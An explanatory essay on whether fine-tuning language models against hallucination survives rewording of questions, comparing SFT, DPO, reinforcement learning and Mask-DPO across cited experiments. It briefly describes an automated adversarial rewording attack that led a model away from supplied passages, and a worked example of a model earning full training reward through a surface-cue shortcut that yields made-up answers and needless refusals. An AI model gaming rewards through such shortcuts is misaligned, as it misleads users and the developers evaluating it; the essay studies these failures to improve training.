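# Does Training Against Hallucination Hold Up When Questions Are Reworded?

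## The claim and the terms it uses

A language model can answer a question correctly and then get the same question wrong when it is reworded. Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with school algebra in *SECA*, a study of rewordings that make models err. Asked "what is the value of p in 24 = 2p?", a model may reply that p is 12, because 24 divided by 2 is 12. Asked "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?", the same model may give a wrong number and a bad explanation. Liang and colleagues wrote this pair as an illustration, then ran experiments to look for real ones.

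Wrong answers of this kind are called hallucinations. Developers try to eliminate them by fine-tuning the model (adjusting its internal weights in a further round of training) so that it states fewer falsehoods, keeps to a text it has been given, or admits when it lacks an answer. Critics argue that this training fits the model to the wording of the training prompts, so rewording a question can bring the hallucination back.

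### What counts as a hallucination

In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) use "hallucination" to mean text that is fluent and grammatical but false or unsupported by outside evidence. The fluency makes the error hard to spot.

Such text can go wrong against two different standards. Factuality is agreement with facts about the world. A model that credits Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone, an example from Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, fails on factuality. Faithfulness is agreement with a text supplied alongside the question. In another of their examples, the supplied passage places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, and the model's summary moves it to the mountain ranges of central Africa. That is a faithfulness error, and a reader needs only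 the passage to catch it. (Huang and colleagues also file ignored instructions and self-contradiction under faithfulness. The narrower sense is the useful one for rewording tests.)

The two standards can conflict. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) includes questions that come with a deliberately false passage, so the faithful answer is untrue. Training a model to trust its own knowledge could plausibly make it do worse on those questions.

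Abstention means saying that one does not know, or that the text does not contain the answer. It avoids a false statement but can still be a fault. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, classify a needless "I don't know" as under-informativeness, which they separate from hallucination. Sharma and colleagues treat a refusal as unfaithful if the passage contained the answer. The same refusal can therefore count as a hallucination in one study and as something else in another, so it is worth checking the definitions before comparing the studies' numbers.

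### How often current models guess

Hallucination persists in the newest models. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis puts factual questions from law, health, software engineering and other fields to models and publishes a "hallucination rate" for each. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the formula:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partially correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

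The rate excludes correct answers, so it measures only how a model handles the questions it doesn't get right. A model that declines to answer all of those questions scores 0%.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 59% at its maximum effort setting and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November. Google's models guess far less. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 11% and Gemini 4 Argon 4%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra both scored 50%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October. When the test came out a year earlier, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

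These rates cover only the questions a model did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of the questions right, so its 11% applies to the other 42%, which means it answered fewer than one question in twenty wrongly overall. A model can also be accurate and still have a high rate. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, at 79%, but its net score of 67 (roughly, correct answers minus wrong ones) implies that it gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions it did not get right. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%. Because the test compares finished models on a fixed set of questions, it cannot show what any round of training changed or whether a low rate would hold if the questions were reworded.

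### How developers train against it

Alansari and Luqman sort remedies for hallucination into four families: better prompts, retrieval of outside documents, structured reasoning, and changes to the model or its training. Alignment-based mitigation belongs to the last family and covers any fine-tuning, with examples, preferences or rewards, that aims to make the model hallucinate less. The natural comparison is with the untuned model, which is the same model before that fine-tuning.

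The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good answers to imitate and include no examples of bad answers. Training then raises the probability that the model produces each word of the good answers.

Preference training adds a bad answer for contrast. The most common version is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It minimises this loss:

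$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the preferred answer and $y^-$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability from a frozen copy made before DPO began. Each fraction measures how much more or less likely an answer has become. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$, often around 0.1, controls how close the model stays to the frozen copy (a larger value keeps it closer). $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the pairs in the training set.

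In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model is asked for the mother of Afonso II, the third king of Portugal, and answers Queen Urraca of Castile. The right answer is Dulce of Barcelona, so Dulce is $y^+$ and Urraca is $y^-$. Suppose the frozen copy gives them probabilities of 2% and 6%. At the start of training, both fractions equal 1, the bracket inside $\sigma$ is 0, and the loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$. If training changes the model's probabilities to 4% for Dulce and 3% for Urraca, the fractions become 2 and 0.5, the bracket becomes $0.1 \times (\log 2 - \log 0.5) \approx 0.14$, and the loss drops to about 0.63.

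The loss depends only on how the answers compare. If Dulce had fallen to 1% and Urraca to 0.75%, the loss would still be 0.63, even though the right answer would be less likely than it was before training. The prompt enters the formula only as the exact string $x$. The formula has no term for other ways of asking about Afonso's mother, so any improvement on those has to come from how the network generalises.

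Someone also has to decide which answer in a pair is better, which is hard for long answers because a page of biography may mix true and false statements. FActScore, a measure from Min and colleagues (2023), uses a language model to split an answer into short, single-fact claims. An automatic checker then looks up each claim in a reference source, usually Wikipedia, and the score is the percentage of claims that the source supports. "Afonso II, a son of Queen Urraca, was the third king of Portugal" contains one false claim and one true one, so it scores 50%. A known weakness of the measure is that a model can raise its score by leaving out doubtful claims, so it helps to see the raw counts as well.

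In *FLAME* (2024), Lin, Gao and colleagues used FActScore both to pick training pairs and to grade the results. They trained Llama-2 7B, a small open model, to write biographies of 500 people and tested it on 183. In the successful version, the model wrote several biographies of each person, and they used FActScore to pair better ones with worse ones. DPO on these pairs raised the score from 37.9 after SFT to 41.6. The average biography gained two correct facts and lost about one wrong one, so the improvement did not come simply from stating fewer facts.

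Lin and colleagues also trained the model on biographies it had written with the help of retrieved documents. These were much more accurate (55.4), but SFT on them left the model at 35.7, below the 37.9 it reached by imitating its own unaided biographies. Using them as the preferred answers in DPO lowered the score to 23.5. The researchers think the likely cause is that these biographies contained facts that were new to the model, so the training encouraged it to make claims it had no basis for.

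Reinforcement learning drops the fixed pairs. The model writes answers, a grader scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the usual setup, which Huang and colleagues describe, the grader is a second model that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. Lin and colleagues observe that such graders tend to like long, detailed answers, and that longer answers carry more false claims. A factuality reward scores the share of correct facts instead. (They built a reward of this kind but used it to select DPO pairs, as a substitute for full reinforcement learning.)

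Developers can use any of these methods to train a model to decline. They might pair questions the model gets wrong with "I don't know" as the target answer, or reward a refusal more than a wrong answer. Lin and colleagues mention work by Kang and colleagues (2024) that teaches models to abstain, or to give less detail, on unfamiliar questions. Success depends on whether the model learns to recognise that it lacks an answer or learns which phrasings tended to come with a refusal.

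### How far the test lies from the training

A distribution shift is any difference between the training prompts and the test prompts. Some shifts are much larger than others. The table lists four, from smallest to largest, assuming the training set contained the plain question about Afonso's mother.

| Shift | Example of a test prompt |
|---|---|
| Same question, reworded | Afonso II, Portugal's third king, was the son of which woman? |
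| New question format | The original question with four names to choose from |
| New topic | What is the capital of Saudi Arabia? |
| New task | Summarise this article about the Nile |

A reworded question keeps the original's meaning and correct answer, which is a stricter condition than looking similar. Liang and colleagues point out that 24 = 2p and 24 = 3p look almost identical but have different solutions. They accept a rewording only if each version implies the other, nothing essential is missing, nothing has been added, and the meaning and correct answer are unchanged. A judge model, which is a language model used for grading, checks these conditions.

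A model that copes with a large shift in the table may not cope with the smaller ones, because most tests change one thing and hold the rest fixed. The biography experiment asked about people who were not in the training set, but it always asked for a biography. The gain carried over to new names, but the experiment did not test new phrasings. A model could also handle every rewording of the Afonso question and still invent facts about chemistry because it has learned little chemistry.

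### Three claims

People who say that training against hallucination is brittle may have any of three claims in mind.

The weakest version of the claim is that tuned models still fail on some rewordings. A few bad answers from one finished model are enough to establish it. Sharma and colleagues, for example, searched automatically for rewordings that would lead models away from a supplied text. They tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on questions with deliberately false passages. Of the answers that had been faithful under the original wording, 70% became unfaithful under their most effective search. This is a serious weakness, but the model may have been just as fragile, or more so, before its developers trained it, in which case the training did not cause the weakness.

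A second claim is that gains shrink on new topics or tasks. A gain is the difference in performance between the tuned and untuned models, so testing this claim requires running both models on the new material. It doesn't require reworded questions. A gain might shrink because the model lacks relevant knowledge, not because of how the questions are phrased.

The critics' real charge is the third claim, that the training overfitted to wording, meaning that a gain appears on the wording used in training and largely vanishes on reworded questions. Testing this requires the untuned model's score on the same rewordings. Suppose a tuned model gets 80% of the original questions right and 60% of the reworded ones. Its wording gap, the first score minus the second, is 20 points, but that gap alone doesn't show whether the training overfitted. If the untuned model scored 50% and 30%, the gap was already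 20 points, and training added 30 points on both sets, so the improvement carried over in full. If the untuned model scored 62% and 58% instead, the training overfitted, because it added 18 points on the original wording and only 2 on the rewordings, widening the gap from 4 points to 20.

The tuned model's scores are identical in the two cases, so we cannot tell the cases apart by testing only that model. The untuned model also needs to be tested on the same rewordings, since one set may be easier than another.

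## Theoretical reasons for and against transfer to new wording

Critics have reasons to expect overfitting that come from how training works, before anyone runs a test. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, list unpredictable misgeneralisation after fine-tuning among the field's open problems. Spelled out, the argument for overfitting has four premises:

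1. Training computes its loss only on the training prompts.
2. Several different rules fit those prompts equally well.
3. Some of those rules rely on surface cues, such as a stock phrase or a layout.
4. Nothing in the loss favours the rule that tracks truth or evidence.

If all four hold, a model can reach the lowest possible loss with a rule that fails as soon as someone rewords the question.

Premise 1 follows from how the loss is defined. As in the DPO formula, the loss has no term for reworded prompts, so two models that behave alike on every training prompt have the same loss, however much they differ on other prompts. Reinforcement learning samples new answers, but only for the same prompts. Premise 2 is hard to deny for a network with billions of weights and a few thousand training examples. Premise 3 depends on the data, which developers can change.

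Premise 4 is the weakest. It is roughly true of the loss, but the conclusion follows only if nothing in the whole training process favours the right rule. Fine-tuning proceeds in small steps from a model that has already learned from a huge amount of text, so it tends to find whichever rule is easiest to build from what the model already has. That might be a surface cue or the general rule. The argument therefore shows that overfitting can happen, but not how often it does.

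### How a shortcut earns full reward

A shortcut is a rule that gives the right output in training for the wrong reason. Suppose developers want a model to answer questions about a passage and to decline if the passage lacks the answer. They train it on 500 answerable questions from dataset A and 500 unanswerable ones from dataset B, whose prompts all happen to begin with "According to the passage". A correct answer or a correct refusal earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0.

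A model that declines when the passage lacks the answer can earn 1,000 out of 1,000. So can a model that declines when the prompt looks like dataset B. The two come apart only on prompts that training never included:

| Test prompt | Model that checks the passage | Model that recognises dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, worded like A | Answers | Answers |
| Unanswerable, worded like A | Declines | Makes up an answer |
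| Answerable, worded like B | Answers | Declines needlessly |
| Unanswerable, worded like B | Declines | Declines |

More training on the same data won't help. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, samples a group of answers to each prompt and weights each answer by its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. Once every sampled answer earns 1, the numerator is 0 and the reward no longer changes the model. If the developers add 50 answerable questions from dataset B, the shortcut earns only 1,000 out of 1,050, which leaves errors for training to correct.

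*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025; not the *FLAME* team) reports a shortcut of this sort. The team fine-tuned two open models, one Qwen and one Llama, on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Every training prompt named the moves Up, Down, Left and Right. The tuned Qwen model solved 98% of puzzles like those in training, but none when the prompt named the moves 1, 2, 3 and 4 instead.

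To find out whether the model had lost the skill or was ignoring the instruction, the researchers kept the new instruction in the prompt but scored the answers by the old names. Success returned to 93%, so the model was still solving the puzzles but writing the old names, such as "Up". Early in training, both models had mostly used the new names correctly, and that ability faded as training went on, so the training caused the failure. However, renaming the moves is a larger shift than rewording a question because it changes the correct output.

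### What favours transfer

The best reason to expect transfer is that pretraining has already taught the model that many phrasings mean the same thing. If the network processes two phrasings in similar ways, a change to its weights should affect both. Suppose one small SFT step, of size $\eta$, raises the probability of answer $y$ to the original prompt $x$. The effect on the reworded prompt $x'$ is approximately

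$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x') \approx \eta\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x') \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Each $\nabla_\theta$ term lists how strongly the answer's log-probability depends on each weight. If both prompts rely on the same weights in the same way, the product is large and positive, and answers to the reworded question improve too. The product is near zero when the prompts rely on different weights, so answers to the reworded question barely improve.

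The overlap between two phrasings has to be measured, and even large models can't always retrieve the facts they store. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Given the text that originally led up to each fact, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could complete 95–98% of them. A fact counted as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two phrasings of the direct question ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two of the reverse ("Who played their first gig at the Boardwalk?"). Without reasoning first, the models failed this stricter test on 25–33% of the facts. Reverse questions account for part of that, so the figure overstates the effect of wording alone. Overlap can also spread a shortcut, because two prompts that open with the same phrase overlap even if only one is answerable.

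A second consideration is that many training methods penalise the model for moving far from where it started. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, give the usual objective for reinforcement learning:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty that grows as the model's answers drift from those of the frozen copy, so a model that handled rewordings well before training has some protection against getting worse at them. But both terms are averages over training prompts, so the penalty only indirectly limits drift on reworded prompts. It also doesn't help a model that already hallucinated on those rewordings before training.

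Penalising changes to a model during training slows all learning, including the learning developers want. Lin and colleagues tried such penalties on Sokoban. When they penalised the squared change in the Llama model's weights at their strongest setting, success with renamed moves rose from 0% to between 48% and 67%, but success on the ordinary puzzles dropped from 92% to 77%. Penalising changes in the Qwen model's output probabilities, again at the strongest setting, left success with renamed moves at 1% or below.

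Varying the training prompts worked much better. Lin and colleagues replaced the move names in each training example with random words and defined each word in the prompt, so writing "Up" regardless of the instruction no longer worked in training. Both models then solved 84–92% of puzzles with unseen names and still solved 91% of the ordinary ones. Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *PAFT*, apply the same idea to ordinary tasks by drawing each training prompt at random from a set of synthetic ones, and they report that the resulting models also handle prompts outside the set.

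Variation removes only the shortcuts that it contradicts. Random move names did not make the Sokoban models reliably better at larger puzzles. On the hardest ones, Qwen's success rate fell from 19% to 9%, while Llama's rose from 8% to 12%. In the refusal example, rewording every prompt repeatedly could still leave a shortcut in place, because dataset B might also differ from dataset A in topic or passage length. Developers would need answerable and unanswerable questions that match in topic and passage length.

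### Teaching new facts and changing behaviour

Fine-tuning can teach a model new facts, or it can change how the model uses facts it already has, for example by making it decline to answer more often. Learning new facts is more at risk of failing to transfer to reworded questions, because the training data may present each fact in only one wording.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, ran the main experiment on this. They invented 100,000 people and trained small models from scratch on six-sentence biographies with details such as birth date, university and employer. Then they fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on the same kinds of questions about the other half. With one biography per person, a model could reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. With five biographies per person,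 each worded differently and with the sentences shuffled, it answered 96.6% correctly. With five differently worded biographies but a fixed sentence order, it answered 41% correctly, so varying the order helped as well as varying the wording.

Allen-Zhu and Li traced the failure to how the models had stored the facts. When the sentences always came in the same order, a simple classifier reading the model's internal state could not predict the employer from the person's name, and succeeded only just before the employer appeared in the text. The model had linked the employer to the preceding sentences, so it could not retrieve the employer when a question gave only the name. Larger models and different fine-tuning settings did not fix this.

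Varied wording in training also helps in experiments that add facts to existing models. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), accuracy on unseen prompts was about 55% when training used one prompt and above 90% when it used ten. In *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025), the benefit levelled off at about three paraphrases of each fact. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) reports that as a 32-billion-parameter model learned more facts, its recall failed earlier on paraphrased questions than on direct ones.

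*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) found that a model can learn new facts from a single phrasing and still recall them under new wording, if it was first trained on other facts in several phrasings. The researchers trained two copies of a small model on 1,000 invented capitals, one on plain statements only and the other on five forms of each fact. Both copies then had identical training on 1,000 new capitals, all written as "The capital of X is Y." Both could complete that sentence almost perfectly. Given the prompt "- Capital of X:", which was in neither copy's training data, the copy that started with only plain statements never produced the right capital, while the other did so 97.7% of the time.

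The second copy had learned how to respond to different kinds of request before it learned the new facts. Practice on currencies instead of capitals worked nearly as well (90%), and even practice on capitals with wrong answers reached 64%. This is encouraging for large models, which have been trained on many ways of asking a question. But with practice, accuracy rose only from 4% to 17% on "X's capital is", and it fell from 90% to 80% on "The city that is the capital of X is". *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (Xu and Chen, 2025) reaches a compatible theoretical result. It shows that fine-tuning can make stored facts retrievable even if the fine-tuning data doesn't include them, provided the data covers enough of the sentence patterns in which those facts first appeared in training.

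Porwal, S and colleagues (2026) give a possible example of the problem in *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on 1,260 questions and answers about a software library. The model got about 80% of the test questions right, but those closely resembled the training questions. They then put 39 of the library's function and parameter names through a series of tests, dropping each name at its first failure. The model described 23 of the names acceptably. When given a description and asked for the name, it got 9 of those 23 right. It could pick only 1 of the 9 out of a list of similar names, and it failed the final reasoning test on that one.

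These results are weaker evidence about wording than they may appear, because asking for a name from a description reverses the question and the other tests change the task. The researchers also compared the tuned model with reference answers, not with the untuned model. They acknowledge that the dataset was small and that they tested only the smallest Llama-2 model. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026) documents a similar limit more carefully. The models in that study memorised at least 97% of new biomedical and academic facts but answered only 5–18% of questions that required chaining two of them. This failure to use new facts would occur however the questions were phrased.

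Changing behaviour avoids the storage problem, as long as the training answers stay within what the model knows. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested what the base model knew by breaking each training answer into claims and asking the model five differently phrased questions about each one. They kept a claim if the answers to at least two questions supported it and the answers to no more than two contradicted it. Then they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on three versions of the data, in which the model knew all, half or none of the factual claims.

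On biographies, 52% of claims were supported with the all-known data, compared with 40% and 39% with the other two training sets. But the all-known model also refused 214 of 500 biographies, compared with 4 for the none-known model, and stated fewer correct facts in total. All three training sets contained the same number of refusals. A likely explanation is that refusals matched missing knowledge only in the all-known set, so only that set fit the rule "decline when you don't know." In the other sets, the model was also trained on confident answers to things it did not know. The biography test used one fixed prompt, so it did not test whether the improvement would survive a rewording.

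### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Some researchers think the training method determines how well a model generalises. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to copy even the incidental words of an example answer. Reinforcement learning rewards results and tends to change the model less, because it trains on the model's own answers. But the numbered argument still applies to reinforcement learning, because the refusal shortcut earned full reward and a model trained this way could learn it as easily as one trained with SFT.

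The slogan for this view comes from the title of a paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. In training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt said so. Reinforcement learning raised success under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while SFT lowered it to 3.4%. The gap was larger in a navigation task that switched from compass directions to "left" and "right", where the share of correct steps rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3% with SFT. However, Chu and colleagues still needed a first round of SFT to stabilise the model's output format. Both tests also changed the rules of the task, so they provide little direct evidence about reworded factual questions.

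Lin and colleagues ran their Sokoban experiments in reply to this work, and blamed the unchanging prompts. They also repeated the card game, where a Llama model trained with face cards always worth 10 scored 0% when they were all worth 5, and one trained with varied values scored 64%. When face cards were worth 11, 12 and 13, as in the original experiment, training on varied prompts alone reached only 6%, perhaps because the larger numbers make the arithmetic harder. Adding worked reasoning to the training answers raised that to 89%, compared with 76% for reinforcement learning.

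Later papers disagree about how much of the gap is real. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning generalises better and tries to close the gap by filtering the SFT data. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) objects that the original experiment used no long worked reasoning and that a well-known follow-up trained only briefly. It adds that many comparisons measure whether fine-tuning damages old abilities, not whether new ones generalise.

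Hou and colleagues argue that the usual comparison between SFT and reinforcement learning gives SFT too little data. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT with one correct answer per problem did worse. But reinforcement learning had generated eight answers per problem. SFT on the same total number of answers, about 138,000 including wrong ones, roughly matched reinforcement learning, and SFT on a mixture of answers from two models scored higher. They attribute SFT's improvement to the rarer solution methods that appear in a larger set of answers.

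Both replies make it hard to blame the SFT loss itself, but they don't show that imitation could work without reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues took their worked reasoning from a model trained with reinforcement learning, and 90% of the answers in Hou and colleagues' best mixture also came from such a model.

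## Experiments on factual accuracy: tuned models on new topics and tasks

Researchers who train models for factuality usually test them on people, subjects or tasks that were absent from the training data. These tests don't isolate the effect of wording, because the new prompts change the topic or task as well as the phrasing. A gain that persists on the new prompts can't have depended entirely on the old phrasing, but the change in topic or task alone could explain why a gain disappears.

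### Biography training on other tasks

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, trained two small open models, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion), to write more accurate biographies of famous people. Each model wrote several biographies per person. The researchers used FActScore, the share of a biography's claims that are supported, to pair better biographies with worse ones. This gave 2,730 pairs for Llama 2 and 2,777 for Llama 3.

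They trained each model separately with DPO and with four other preference methods that alter its loss. RSO, in the simplified form they used, stops pushing two answers apart once the gap is wide enough. IPO trains toward a gap of fixed size to avoid overfitting the pairs. KTO treats each answer as simply desirable or undesirable. CPO drops the frozen copy of the model and adds a term for imitating the preferred answer.

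The test set had 44 biographies and three tasks not included in training: 100 requests for an open-ended explanation, 986 questions with a false premise, and 946 short factual questions such as "What languages did Mila Kunis speak as a child?" One false-premise question asks why Albert Einstein won the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics, when he actually won the 1921 prize. The table gives the results for DPO, with FActScore for the biographies and explanations and accuracy for the other two tasks.

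| Test | Llama 2 untuned | Llama 2 after DPO | Llama 3 untuned | Llama 3 after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 82.1 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 91.9 |
| Open-ended explanations | 60.4 | 62.4 | 69.1 | 72.3 |
| False-premise questions | 23.0 | 36.2 | 82.9 | 56.0 |
| Short factual questions | 68.1 | 65.1 | 74.3 | 70.2 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that performance on unfamiliar tasks either rises minimally or falls, by as much as 8.47%. That figure comes from Llama 3, whose average over all four tests fell 8.47 percentage points after RSO training, from 78.18 to 69.71. The average includes biographies, where RSO helped. On the three new tasks alone, the average fell 12.4 points, mostly because accuracy on the false-premise questions fell from 82.9% to 47.3%.

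This conclusion fits Llama 3 better than Llama 2. Llama 2's average rose by 4 to 5 points under all five methods, because it improved a lot on the false-premise questions. Open-ended explanations, the task most like writing a biography, improved in nine of the ten training runs. After DPO, Llama 3's explanations contained about two more correct facts and one fewer wrong fact on average, so that gain did not come from saying less. Scores on short factual questions fell in all ten runs. IPO, the method designed to avoid overfitting, caused the largest drop, from 74.3% to 56.2%, and also made Llama 3's biographies slightly worse.

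### Too little change or the wrong change

Yuan and colleagues consider two explanations for the poor results. In under-alignment, the training is so superficial that the model's behaviour hardly changes on new prompts. In over-alignment, the model has learned a feature of the training data unrelated to accuracy, which changes its behaviour on new prompts in unwanted ways. Their example is a model that learns to write vague praise, such as "his insights are unparalleled", and then does so when asked what Einstein contributed.

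To decide between them, they measured how far training had changed the model's choice of words. The tuned model writes an answer. At each position, the untuned model receives the same prompt and the same answer so far, and the researchers check how highly it ranks the token (a word or part of a word) that the tuned model wrote next:

$$\delta_i = \text{rank}_{\text{untuned}}(t_i) - \text{rank}_{\text{tuned}}(t_i)$$

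If the tuned model's first choice is the untuned model's fourth choice, $\delta_i$ is 3. Any token with $\delta_i$ above zero counts as shifted. In Llama 2's answers, shifted tokens were almost three times as common in biographies as in open-ended explanations. The researchers conclude that under-alignment is the main cause of the failure.

The measurement doesn't cover the worst failures. It compares biographies with open-ended explanations on Llama 2, whose explanations had improved under all five methods. The biggest loss was on false-premise questions with Llama 3, where accuracy on 986 questions fell from 82.9% to 47.3%. At least 350 correct answers became wrong, so the model's behaviour must have changed considerably.

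In another experiment, they trained Llama 2 on more biography pairs, and its accuracy on short factual questions dropped sharply. This is also evidence against under-alignment, because more pairs should have helped if the model had learned too little. Counting tokens also treats all changes alike, although changing one year in a date can make a true sentence false.

Most importantly for the critics' argument, under-alignment is compatible with overfitting to wording. A model that had learned to be careful only when a prompt asks for "a short biography" would change its answers to those prompts and behave much as before on everything else, which is the pattern Yuan and colleagues observed. A better comparison would count shifted tokens when the model describes the same people in response to a reworded request.

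### Preferences over single facts

Yuan and colleagues suspect that comparing whole biographies is too coarse, since the model can't tell which of many claims made one biography worse. Their remedy, APEFT, adds training pairs about one fact at a time:

1. ChatGPT splits the biographies in the original pairs into single-fact statements.
2. The model repeatedly judges whether each statement is true or false, with random sampling so that its answers can vary.
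3. The researchers keep only the statements that the model judges correctly some of the time, since it seems to have partial knowledge of those.
4. The true-or-false question becomes the prompt, with a correct judgement as the preferred answer and an incorrect one as the rejected answer.

This added 2,063 pairs per model. The researchers report an average improvement of 3.45%, close to the average gain over the untuned models in their results. That gain was about 5.8 points for Llama 2 but only 1.0 for Llama 3, so much of the benefit for Llama 3 was in undoing the damage from biography training.

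Under all five methods, the new pairs raised Llama 3's accuracy on false-premise and short factual questions but lowered its score for open-ended explanations. In the KTO run, false-premise accuracy rose from 65.9% to 96.8%, while the explanation score fell from 69.2 to 64.7, below the untuned model's 69.1. With Llama 2, the explanations improved too.

As a control, Yuan and colleagues replaced the true-or-false pairs with pairs built from trivia questions. Llama 3 then answered 78–82% of the short factual questions correctly, compared with 74.3% before any training, but it did even worse on false premises than it had after biography training alone. (One row of biography results is identical for both models in this control, probably because of a copying error, so small differences deserve little weight.) Practice at answering questions seems to have made the model more willing to answer questions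 that have no correct answer, whereas practice at judging statements helped with both kinds of question. The results evidently depended a great deal on which pairs were used, and the two sets of pairs differed in task more than in phrasing.

### Training on sentences instead of whole answers

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, also wanted finer feedback, but they changed the loss. For an answer made of sentences $s_1, \dots, s_N$, each log-ratio in the DPO loss is a sum with one term per sentence:

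$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \rho_i, \qquad \rho_i = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_i\mid x, s_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i\mid x, s_{<i})}$$

Here $s_{<i}$ stands for the sentences before $s_i$. Suppose the preferred answer says that Afonso II was the third king of Portugal and then wrongly names Queen Urraca as his mother. It may still be the better of the two answers, in which case DPO makes both sentences more likely. Mask-DPO leaves out the terms that would teach the wrong lesson:

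$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mask-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{correct}(y^+)} \rho_i \;-\; \beta \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{incorrect}(y^-)} \rho_j\right)\right]$$

The new loss counts only correct sentences in the preferred answer and incorrect sentences in the rejected answer. It therefore doesn't reward the false sentence about Urraca or penalize true sentences in a rejected answer. Like DPO, it doesn't account for other phrasings of the prompt.

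The training set was also much broader than biographies, with 8,046 questions covering 2,682 topics. The researchers sampled several answers to each question from Llama 3.1 8B. ANAH-v2, a model they had built to detect hallucinated sentences, marked each sentence as correct or not. For each question, they then paired the answers with the highest and lowest shares of correct sentences. They tested the tuned model on 177 questions of the same kind about unseen topics, and on 183 biographies.

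| Test and grader | Correct, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar questions, ANAH-v2 (sentences in total) | 461 → 548 | 476 → 161 | 49.19% → 77.53% |
| Similar questions, FActScore (facts per answer) | 5.95 → 5.90 | 21.29 → 18.59 | 19.43% → 25.56% |
| Biographies, FActScore (facts per answer) | 16.83 → 12.16 | 31.57 → 15.24 | 30.29% → 39.39% |

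The first row uses ANAH-v2, the same grader that built the training pairs, so the model may partly have learned to score well with that grader. FActScore wasn't used to build the pairs, and under it the gain on the same questions is 6 points instead of 28. The two scales aren't directly comparable, because ANAH-v2 counts sentences and FActScore counts smaller claims. But the gain is also smaller relative to the starting score, at 32% under FActScore and 58% under ANAH-v2. The improvement still looks real, because the average answer lost almost three wrong facts and almost no correct ones.

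Ordinary DPO, without masking, reached 68.44% under ANAH-v2 and 23.43% under FActScore on the same kind of data, so masking added about a third of the total gain under either grader.

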